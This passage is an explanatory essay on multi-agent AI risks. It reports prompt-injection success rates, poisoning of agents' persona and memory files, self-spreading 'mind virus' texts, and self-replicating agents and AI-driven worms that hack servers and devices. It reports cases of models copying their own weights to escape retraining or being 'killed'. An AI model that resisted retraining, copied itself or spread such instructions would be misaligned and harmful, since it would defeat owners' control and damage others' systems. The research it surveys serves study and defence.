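Even if prompt injection is a fundamental flaw, successful attacks can become rare. The clearest evidence comes from the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested models against injection attacks in 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, Anthropic's April 2026 summary of the results, gives a success rate for a single attempt of about 18% against Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Doug and Mira, and 0.1% against the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Later, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In another Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

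False reports seem to have become rarer too. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, found that the rate of dishonest summaries in a coding test had fallen to 4.6%, from 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. This problem is similar to Ash's, but a coding test can't establish whether an agent would go back and check the mailbox.

Indirect prompt injection remains harder to stop than direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which were 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. If 97.13% means that 2.87% of attacks get through, and if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even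 chance of at least one success within about 24 attempts. Attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one wording will usually resist it again, but an attacker can vary the wording, and an agent on the open web may meet many attackers.

These percentages also depend heavily on the test. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6%, depending on where the agent was working. Li and colleagues report that attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded no more than 1% of the time on two older benchmarks. When they ran the same models in OpenClaw and tried to get planted text into the files that the agent rereads in later sessions, the attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 62.0% against Sonnet 4.5. The easiest file to poison was the one describing the agent's persona, perhaps because it looks less important than the file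 of operating instructions.

Those figures overstate the everyday danger. Li and colleagues built the benchmark from attacks that had already worked on an OpenClaw agent using another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so weak attacks had dropped out. Both GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 have successors by now. But the comparison between scaffolds is useful whatever the exact rates, because the model and the attacks stay the same:

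| Scaffold, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Planted text reached the agent's lasting files | Agent completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| ZeroClaw | 18.7% | 75.3% |
| SeClaw | 6.0% | 50.0% |

ZeroClaw, one of the scaffolds designed for security, stopped most of these attacks while completing almost as many tasks. It did less well when the attack text was already in the files, cutting harmful actions from 69.3% to 30.0% but completing only 64.0% of tasks, compared with OpenClaw's 81.3%. An owner who can't change the model can therefore still prevent many harmful actions by changing the software around it. More training is a less certain remedy. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and suggests that a large collection of attacks may contain the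 same one many times.

Better resistance to hidden instructions wouldn't have prevented most of what went wrong in February. Li and colleagues deliberately excluded attackers who can message the agent, but all four of the main failures began with someone messaging an agent. Aditya asked Ash for the emails rather than hiding an instruction in a web page, and Ash wrongly treated him as entitled to them.

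The recent evidence on that kind of mistake is thinner and less encouraging. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation for those models, notes that resistance to indirect injection had improved again. But it lists as a relative weakness that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, and adds that the model sometimes overstated what its users had authorised. A scaffold that checks ID numbers would catch someone impersonating Chris. It would help less with a real colleague who is allowed to see only some of the owner's emails, because the agent then has to know what each person is allowed to ask for.

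## How instructions and errors pass from agent to agent

Doug could warn Mira about Natalie because the two agents read the same channel, and a bad instruction could have travelled the same way. One agent writes text, a second reads it, acts on it and writes something itself, and a third reads that. The instruction stops spreading if the next agent never sees the text, ignores it or doesn't pass it on.

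Text passed between agents can cause harm without being an instruction. Suppose a wholesaler's invoice agent misreads a poor scan and enters a supplier's price in a spreadsheet as £4.10 instead of £41.00. A second agent, which uses the spreadsheet to plan stock, recommends a bulk order because the price looks low. A third places the order. Nobody has attacked the company, and the second and third agents have done their jobs correctly with the information they had. But the spreadsheet doesn't show that an agent read the price from a poor scan, so the third agent has no particular reason to check the invoice.

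### Direct messages and shared places

An agent can send text directly to another agent in an email, a chat message or an orchestrator's brief to a subagent. Agents can also pick up text from a place they all use. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, treats these as separate routes by which one agent's bad behaviour could spread to many others.

Instructions and errors can spread through places that agents share. In a code repository, one agent may leave a comment recommending an unsafe shortcut, and every coding agent that later opens the file may follow it. In a memory store, where a company's agents save notes for each other, a wrong note can resurface months later when a search matches it. A popular website can spread an instruction or error to agents that have unrelated owners and never message each other.

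A direct message affects one recipient at a time, so it spreads only if recipients keep forwarding it. A shared file can affect every agent that reads it, even if none of them passes it on. Anderson argues that a single event in a shared place, such as the one large repository where all of an AI company's agents work, could therefore do far more damage than people expect. But an administrator can correct a shared file once, whereas the recipients of a forwarded message may be hard to find. The two routes often combine, as when OpenAI's agents shared an improvised message board in July 2026.

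### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists have an equation for illnesses that people can catch again after recovering. It also roughly fits text that an agent can pick up again after someone has cleaned its files:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

Here i is the share of agents affected, and di/dt is how fast that share is changing. β, the transmission rate, is the number of agents that one affected agent would affect per hour if all the others were unaffected. γ, the recovery rate, is the share of affected agents that return to normal each hour. The first term includes both i and 1 − i because an affected agent has to reach an unaffected one, which happens less often once most agents are affected.

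Suppose the transmission rate β is 0.4 per hour and the recovery rate γ is 0.1 per hour. An affected agent recovers after ten hours on average and, early on, affects about four others in that time. If one agent in a thousand is affected at the start, the number at first doubles about every 2.3 hours. The share reaches 37.5% after about 22 hours and 70% after about 31, then settles at 1 − γ/β, or 75%, where new cases and recoveries cancel out.

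If β is only 0.08, an affected agent passes the text to an average of 0.8 others before it recovers, so each round is smaller than the last and the text dies out. The tipping point is where β equals γ, which is 0.1 here. Cutting β from 0.4 to 0.2 would still leave half the agents affected, but cutting it below 0.1 would eventually leave none, so a defence can end the spread without stopping every transmission.

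*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar threshold. If an affected agent passes the text on with probability p each time it meets another agent, the text tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/p others. That means more than two others at p = 0.5 and more than 20 at p = 0.05.

The numbers in the worked example are invented, and real agents depart from the model in several ways. The model assumes that any agent can meet any other, but a subagent may talk only to its orchestrator. It gives all agents the same β, although some language models refuse text that others accept. It also assumes that agents recover independently and at a steady rate, but an administrator may reset a thousand agents at once, or nobody may notice the problem and no agent recovers. Agents that have learned to recognise the text may not be affected by it again, and the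 text can change as agents reword it. Chance also matters when few agents are affected. Even with β at 0.4, a chain that starts from a single agent has about a one in four chance of dying out early.

The model needs an extra term for shared places, because agents can pick up the text there without meeting an affected agent. Suppose 5% of unaffected agents pick it up from a web page each hour and never pass it on, and γ is still 0.1. While the page stays up, a third of the agents will be affected at any time. Someone who counted only affected agents could mistake this for text spreading from agent to agent. Several apparent outbreaks on Moltbook had a source like this.

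### What happened on Moltbook

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum that people could read but where only agents could post, comment and vote. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which prompted them at set intervals to browse the site and possibly post. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and by 31 January the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day, according to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). Agents discussed their own consciousness, declared humanity obsolete and started a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Screenshots spread quickly, and Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity."

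The registration figures were almost useless as a measure of how many agents used the site. The security firm Wiz found the site's database unprotected, and its records showed that 1.5 million claimed agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped one person from registering thousands with a short program. By June the site listed 2.9 million agents, of which about 207,000 had a verified human owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) reports that about 185,000 active agents, roughly 6% of June's registered total, wrote more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

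People also staged much of what made the news. The news site 404 Media discovered that the exposed database had let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most famous screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

Ning Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent woken by a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, but a person will prompt it at odd moments. For each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first fourteen days, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts by their average. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena, including the religion and the anti-human manifestos, and found that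 none had begun with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the site intervened.

The percentages are less certain than the overall picture. Shapira and colleagues found at about the same time that OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to start, so an agent could post irregularly with nobody prompting it. A person could also write posts and have a program release them at regular intervals. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. But each agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so the accounts that returned quickly may just have had more attentive owners. Li's measure of promotional and similar wording had no significant association with timing, so it couldn't confirm the classification.

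The agents that did post for themselves seem to have had little influence on each other. Nearly 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents' writing drifted only modestly over time. Agents didn't adapt to the feedback they received or become more alike after interacting, and no account or idea had a lasting influence. In the model's terms, β was low for ordinary conversation.

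#### Risky instructions and warnings

Moltbook posts also contained instructions. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They classed 7,173 posts (18.4%) as "action-inducing" because they contained a word or phrase from a list that included "run", "use", "must" and "how to". They also sorted the comments by keyword and found that warnings, identified by words such as "unsafe" or "risky", made up a larger share of comments on these posts than on other posts. Insults were rare on both kinds of post.

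Manik and Wang interpret this as agents enforcing norms without human moderators. The evidence for that is thin. Their measure would count a recipe as action-inducing, and a post about running commands will attract the word "risky" partly because of its subject. At least 85% of the posts had no comments, so most instructions went unchallenged. Manik and Wang also assumed that agents had written everything, which the open database makes doubtful. They acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether any agent carried out an instruction, so the 18.4% figure measures wording and is a poor guide to how much harm followed.

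#### The search for self-spreading posts

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for posts that had spread from agent to agent. They started with 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026 and removed a spam campaign for a crypto token, which halved the total. They then used keyword searches and a model acting as judge to pick out about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that seemed written to be repeated.

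The most prominent message asked agents to post in a particular forum, to add the same invitation to their future posts and to save this rule in memory. Seven accounts posting in near-perfect rhythm produced most of the resulting posts, which at first looked like an outbreak when plotted on a timeline. When those accounts stopped, the others soon stopped too. Some agents had followed the request, but there was no sign that they had persuaded any others. Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, but this may have been because of people who had heard about it elsewhere.

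Moltbook is therefore decent evidence that blatant attempts at self-spreading text mostly failed among the agents of early 2026, though a keyword search would have missed subtle ones.

### Experiments with text that agents pass on

Researchers showed in 2024 that text could copy itself between agents under favourable conditions. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi called their version an "AI worm", while Lee and Tiwari (2024) called theirs "Prompt Infection" and compared it to a computer virus. Gu and colleagues described a single image that could compromise a million agents. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, this early work relied on shared memory that stored incoming text and images exactly, so the surrounding software did the copying and the agents didn't have to be persuaded of anything.

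Researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme tested whether ordinary messages could get agents to adopt an idea and spread it themselves. They call such an idea a mind virus. They created mind viruses mostly by having a model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite candidate texts over many generations and keeping those that spread best. The results therefore describe texts selected for spreading, and a typical bad idea would spread much less.

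#### A team of six

In the first set-up, six agents worked on a shared software project. One of them started with the idea in its instructions and could only message the others. After each agent had taken 30 turns, a judge model read every agent's memory file and counted the agent as affected if the file clearly advocated the idea.

Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread among agents on most models. In one run, agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped their assigned work to write software for translating whale calls, and planned to contact whale researchers. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Seriously harmful actions were rare even in affected teams. When the first agent with an idea could message only one teammate, few others took up the idea, because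 that teammate usually did not pass it on.

#### A chain of strangers

The second set-up was closer to the open web. Two agents met, exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost their conversation, keeping only their files. Each agent that had taken up the text then met new agents, and so on. The researchers tried to spread four actions as well as ideas: advertising a crypto coin, secretly marking files, deleting a user's files and running an installation program from an unknown source. They produced texts that spread all four on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at fairly steady rates from one meeting to the next.

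How often an agent passed the text on depended on where it had saved it. Most affected agents put it in the persona file, which is always in their context, and these agents passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that saved it in another file passed it on in 17%, mostly because they didn't bring it up at the next meeting. By the 1/p rule, each agent must have about two meetings for the text to keep spreading in the first case, and about six in the second. An owner could therefore greatly reduce the spread by stopping an agent from editing its own persona file.

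Ideas often changed as they passed from agent to agent. After several meetings, a claim that AI owed its existence to American technology became a note about depending on Linux computers. The text still spread just as well but was no longer political. Each agent reworded the message, usually into something more acceptable to the next agents, and mixed it with its own default instructions. Texts that asked agents to copy them exactly changed less.

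#### What stopped the spread

Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text even when the researchers put it in the model's own persona file; it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't always safer. Agents with tasks to do spread the text less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot. Agents told they were on a social network were more suspicious of strangers. When the researchers built a small copy of Moltbook, their usual methods failed to produce text that kept spreading through posts. Only a version that relied partly on self-copying software had moderate success.

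The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the agent's instructions. It warned that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and told the agent to refuse any request that asked it both to do something and to pass the request on to the next agent. The warning stopped the spread almost completely. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the affected one to clean its files, so the warning raised the recovery rate γ as well as lowering the transmission rate β. The researchers then ran 15 more generations, testing over 150 new texts against warned agents on Haiku 4.5, and none got past the first meeting.

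That result is encouraging but narrow. It covers one model and one way of generating texts, and an attacker with better methods might have more success. The warning could also interfere with ordinary work, since ordinary requests such as "use the new file format and tell the other agents" also ask an agent to do something and pass it on.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. Without one, an attacker can flood a forum with automated posts, and may need to compromise only one agent to get a company's files. They expect the risk to grow if companies use specialised agents that outsiders can reach only through a chain of other agents. They add that once text has spread widely, owners might have to reset most of the affected agents at once, because any that remained could spread it to the rest again.

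#### Bias without an instruction

A warning against self-spreading requests works because the request has to be visible. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of influence without such a request. Language models associate unrelated things in odd ways, so mentioning a particular three-digit number may make a model slightly more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. The researchers tried all 1,000 such numbers to find the strongest links. They then told the first of six agents to love one of these numbers and share that love, and let the conversation pass from agent to agent. Afterwards they asked every agent about its favourite animal, excluding the few conversations that had mentioned the animal linked to the number.

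The bias reached the last agent but weakened along the way. In the first agent, numbers linked to lions produced about 20 times as many "lion" answers as random numbers did. In the sixth, they produced about twice as many. The comparison with random numbers matters because discussing any number changed the answers. The effect in the sixth agent was statistically significant for three of the ten animals.

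A second test, with three agents, used questions about common misconceptions. The third agent averaged 73.8% accuracy when the numbers were chosen to make the model less truthful and 74.2% when they were chosen to make it more truthful, a gap of only 0.4 points. The same model scored 78.7% with neutral instructions and no conversation, so the distraction of discussing numbers lowered accuracy about ten times as much as the hidden bias did. The conference version of *Thought Virus* replaces "Viral Misalignment" in the subtitle with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits the results better.

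These two studies point to different conclusions about defence. Weckbecker and colleagues argue that filters looking for malicious content would miss a hidden bias, and that rewording wouldn't remove it. Anderson agrees that a hidden bias would be much harder to filter or monitor than openly worded text. But so far the hidden bias is weak, fades along the chain and appears in small models from 2024. The links between numbers and animals also vary from model to model, so a chain of agents on different models should break many of them. Openly worded text can spread steadily along a chain and change what agents do, but a one-paragraph warning stopped it. Neither study produced an attack that was both hidden and strong, which would be far more worrying.

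### Deciding whom to believe

Refusing self-spreading requests doesn't protect an agent from false information. The wholesaler's stock-planning agent still has to judge whether a price is right, and it would be useless if it distrusted everything in the spreadsheet. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments that test opposite sides of this problem.

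In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on four simple scripts, called scouts. Each scout reported some of the facts, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. As the rate of lying increased, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy on the route task, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

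The second experiment tested whether agents could pool what they knew. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were divided among them. Anthropic ran this 400 times per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' difficulty lay in the discussion. As also happens in human groups, agents either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't press the point once the group seemed to agree.

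More suspicion would help in the first experiment and do harm in the second. Suppose four agents are choosing a warehouse. The information they share favours the northern site, but one agent reports that it floods every winter. The other three should let the report outweigh everything else if it is true, and ignore it if the agent is lying to steer the company towards the southern site, but the message is the same in both cases. Distrusting any agent that contradicts the majority would stop the liar but also lead the group to ignore an honest warning, while giving lone reports the benefit of the doubt would lead it to accept both.

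However, the trade-off applies when an agent trusts all reports to the same degree. An agent that can tell good reports from bad ones can do well at both tasks, as Mythos 5 did. Such an agent could check the flood records or consider whether the same source had been wrong before. Anthropic points out that people also have institutions for this, such as reputations, courts and peer review, while agents typically meet with no shared history and nothing to lose by lying. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, uses simulations with one compromised agent to study the same trade-off between protecting a team and letting it work together.

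One agent can also mislead another by giving it advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on six recent models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among malicious websites, picking the best deal among listings that included a scam, and choosing the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another agent, running on GPT-5, offered suggestions. The agents doing the tasks knew that the suggestions came from an outside adviser, but not whether the advice was meant to help.

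Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Good advice raised this to 91%, and bad advice cut it to about 31%. Agents that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. Bad advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 75 percentage points on website tasks but only 10 on code tasks. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only 24 tasks, four of them involving websites. The adviser also knew the right answer every time, so it was better informed than most deceptive advisers that agents would meet.

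When the researchers changed the procedure slightly and asked the agents to rate how much each suggestion would help or hurt, the agents could generally tell good advice from bad, but they didn't apply this judgement unless asked. Anthropic reached much the same view of its own models, which understood in the abstract that sources have motives and that agreement isn't proof, but didn't act on this unprompted.

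A scaffold can help with this problem. Robinson and colleagues built one that makes the model rate each piece of advice before acting, keeps a running estimate of how useful the adviser has been, and weighs that against the agent's own ability at the task. They report that it brought performance under bad advice back towards the unadvised level while keeping most of the benefit of good advice. But it needs repeated contact with the same adviser to build a record, and an adviser that can return under a new name would start with a clean one.

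## Whether agents could keep running without an owner

Cleaning up after a bad instruction requires someone who controls the affected agents. An owner can reset an agent or lock its persona file, and an administrator can close its account. One fear about the open web is that agents could keep running after their owners lose control of them or abandon them.

The fear is about agents that nobody can stop. Ines's invoice agent is only a partial example, because although it kept working after she resigned, the wholesaler was still paying for it and anyone in the IT department who noticed it could have switched it off.

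### What such an agent would need

An agent without an owner needs computing power, so it needs either money to rent machines or stolen access to them. It also needs a copy of its model, or continued access to one on somebody else's servers. It has to survive attempts to shut it down too, which is much easier if it has copies running in places nobody knows about.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of tests based on roughly these needs. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts would meet it. RepliBench also scored each task separately, whereas a real agent would have to complete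 the whole series. The result is best read as an early baseline, from a model now several generations old.

### Why open-weight models change the answer

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Providers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers. An earlier post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, imagines an "Agent A" built on Anthropic's coding agent. Its creator gives it $50 and leaves it to do freelance programming jobs and collect the earnings in a crypto wallet. However much Agent A earned, Anthropic could stop it by closing the agent's account. To avoid depending on Anthropic, Agent A would have to steal the weights and find a data centre to run them in.

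Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the company that made it can't recall the copies or see what they are doing. *Into the mist* (2026), published in Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, predicted that once such models could support agents like those on Moltbook, control through proprietary platforms would drop to zero and the agents would multiply as far as the available computing power allowed. Companies that rent out computers could still switch off a machine running an agent if they could identify it.

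Refusals are a weak safeguard here as well. Air and colleagues point out that further training can remove a downloaded model's safety training. In their own tests, the open-weight Qwen models often but inconsistently refused to break into a computer, and sometimes agreed when the same task was explained differently.

### Agents that pay their own way

*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical open-source agent that can cover its computing costs and make a modest profit when someone gives it full internet access and tells it to make as much money as possible. If the return beat ordinary investments, people would have a strong reason to start huge numbers of these agents, and some would drop any legal or ethical limits to earn more. The agents could back themselves up on any computer that could run them, so disabling an agent's server wouldn't get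 rid of it.

The post gives a probability of about 35% that something vaguely like this happens in the next few years, perhaps within a year. Its author thought an agent would need to be only slightly better than the best closed models then on sale, mainly at setting goals and working reliably over long periods. The 35% is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and "vaguely like this" could cover anything from a nuisance to a disaster.

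The economic argument depends on a condition:

r(N) > c

Here N is the number of agents, r(N) is the average income per agent per day when there are N of them, and c is the daily cost of running one. As long as income exceeds cost, the average agent has money left over to pay for copies. Income per agent falls as N grows, because the agents compete for the same work.

Suppose all the online work these agents can do is worth $1,000,000 a day and running an agent costs $20 a day. With 10,000 agents, each earns $100 and has $80 to spare, enough to run four more. With 40,000, each earns $25 and has $5 to spare. With 50,000, each earns $20, so the market can support no more. In practice earnings would be uneven, and some agents would run out of money well before the total reached that limit.

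The $20 figure is invented, but it is close to a published estimate. Air and colleagues put the rent for hardware that can run a capable 27-billion-parameter model at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. At $48 a day, the same market would support fewer than 21,000 agents, unless several could share a machine.

### Whether the profits would last

One reply to the post is that ownerless agents would lose to companies, which can run the same model with cheaper computing and electricity and already have customers. If companies in the example can run an agent for $10 a day, they would keep adding agents until the daily income per agent falls to $10, which happens at 100,000 agents. Ownerless agents start losing money once the total passes 50,000, so all of them would eventually run out of funds without anyone having to hunt them down. Other readers of the post added that margins would narrow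 quickly if everyone tried this, and that the best models might cost too much to run for agents to cover their costs at all.

This is a good objection to the idea that agents could support themselves indefinitely through honest work, but it is less convincing for crime. One reader argued that legitimate businesses won't use up the opportunities for scams and ransomware. A translation agency can take an ownerless agent's customers by charging less, but extortion victims don't choose their extortionist by price. The reader who raised the objection about companies replied that cartels and hostile intelligence agencies also have economies of scale and would take over the criminal market. They might, but a flood of criminal agents with owners would also be worrying. Criminal income must also fall at some point, because victims have limited money and banks and police respond, but that limit could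 be far from the one that competition sets for lawful work.

The costs an agent has to cover can also fall. A government or terrorist group might pay part of those costs because it wants the disruption. If a sponsor covered $10 of each agent's $20, the market in the example would support 100,000 agents instead of 50,000. An agent that steals its computing power has a running cost close to zero, so it would need very little income and might need none.

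### Worms that run on stolen machines

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. Older worms carried a fixed set of break-in techniques, so people could stop them by patching the flaws those techniques exploited. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine it meets. It runs the model on machines it has already captured, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

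They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62%, and the longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. That matters because companies often take months to install a patch. A patch was available for the flaw behind WannaCry, a worm that disrupted Britain's health service in 2017, before the outbreak.

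The result shows that such a worm can work, but it is weak evidence of how far one would get against a defended company, because the researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose. They had not tried to hide the worm, however, so a malicious version could be harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews the experiment and concludes that such a worm might outlast the removal of its original attacker, but that familiar measures would still block its spread. These include patching, dividing up networks, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords.

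#### Copying the whole model

Air and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, asked whether an agent could break into a server and leave behind a complete working copy of a model and its scaffold. Each target had one fairly easy weakness and no other defences. They tested several generations of model, and left out the runs in which the model refused:

| Model | Runs that produced a working copy |
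|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models installed a copy of a Qwen model, not of themselves, because their own weights were out of reach. GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 15% of all its runs, partly because it refused in more than half of them. The Qwen3.6-27B result matters most for ownerless agents, because that model copied its own weights, runs on a single graphics processor (GPU) and is free to download.

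In a further test, the same Qwen model copied itself from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The test shows that copies can make copies, but not how reliably. In repeated tests with a larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, where the targets had different weaknesses. By the 1/p rule from the previous section, a copy that succeeds in 6% of attempts must make about 17 attempts before someone removes it, or the population will shrink.

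Seventeen attempts might not take long. A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Finding 17 suitable targets would be harder. The researchers gave the agent each target's address, and every target had a GPU powerful enough to run the model. Few servers on the public internet have such a GPU, and fewer still are also easy to break into. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory.

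#### Television boxes

Cheap household devices are far more common than GPU servers, and often less secure. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published in October, reports Anthropic's tests of this possibility. Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory for it. The model ran at only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), so a 200-token message would take more than eight minutes.

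Anthropic tested copying separately, on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. No model small enough to run on a few of these devices could yet do the whole job. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with working replicators possible soon afterwards.

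They think such a replicator would spread slowly, taking days to double in number, but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. If it doubled every three days and never ran short of vulnerable devices, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month and about a million in two months.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic had set up the experiment to succeed: the researchers' software launched the agents, the agents had explicit orders to spread, and the target devices required no login (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Anthropic treats the copying results as an upper bound and acknowledges that it doesn't "yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's criticism counts against the more alarming headlines but doesn't affect the forecast much,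 because the forecast depends on how quickly small models improve and how many real devices are as badly protected as the simulated ones.

### Whether an agent would try

People told the agents to spread in all three of these 2026 experiments, but agents have sometimes copied themselves with less direction. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a Fudan University study in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to obey harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials. But the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as scores for the ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

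Current agents therefore seem unlikely to start operating independently in ordinary use, but a criminal can tell an agent to spread, and each copy can carry the same instruction. Some readers of the LessWrong post also worried about natural selection. If copies differ in how well they spread, the traits that help them spread will become more common, whether or not anyone intended those traits.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once listed it as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards, but removed it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release.

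### What has happened outside the laboratory

By the end of October 2026, there appeared to be no confirmed public case of an agent sustaining itself without an owner, or of a worm that carries its own language model. Agents had broken into outside systems, but a reader of *The Agentic Clusterfuck* observed in August that they were running on centrally provided computers at the time, so someone could still turn them off. The same reader predicted that the first self-replicating worm with its own language model would appear in the wild by July 2027.

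The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against worms than against self-funding agents. A worm that spread to thousands of companies would be hard to miss, whereas an abandoned agent that earned $25 a day from small programming jobs would look like any other freelancer.

Worms also face an obstacle that was mostly absent from the laboratory networks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research institute GovAI, identifies the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", break-in techniques that work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and don't need a user to click on anything. GovAI estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop them, worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra harm a year. The estimate covers worms that people build with AI's help, which could do that damage without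 containing an AI model.

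## Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of one model can all make the same mistake without any contact, because they have the same habits and face the same situation. The mistake doesn't have to travel from one machine to the next, as a worm does. A company that runs a thousand instances may therefore overestimate how many separate judgements it has, since on some questions they all amount to a single judgement.

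### What the copies share

Instances of one model have the same weights, so they share everything the model learned in training. A company usually runs them in the same scaffold and often gives them much of the same context, such as a standard instruction file.

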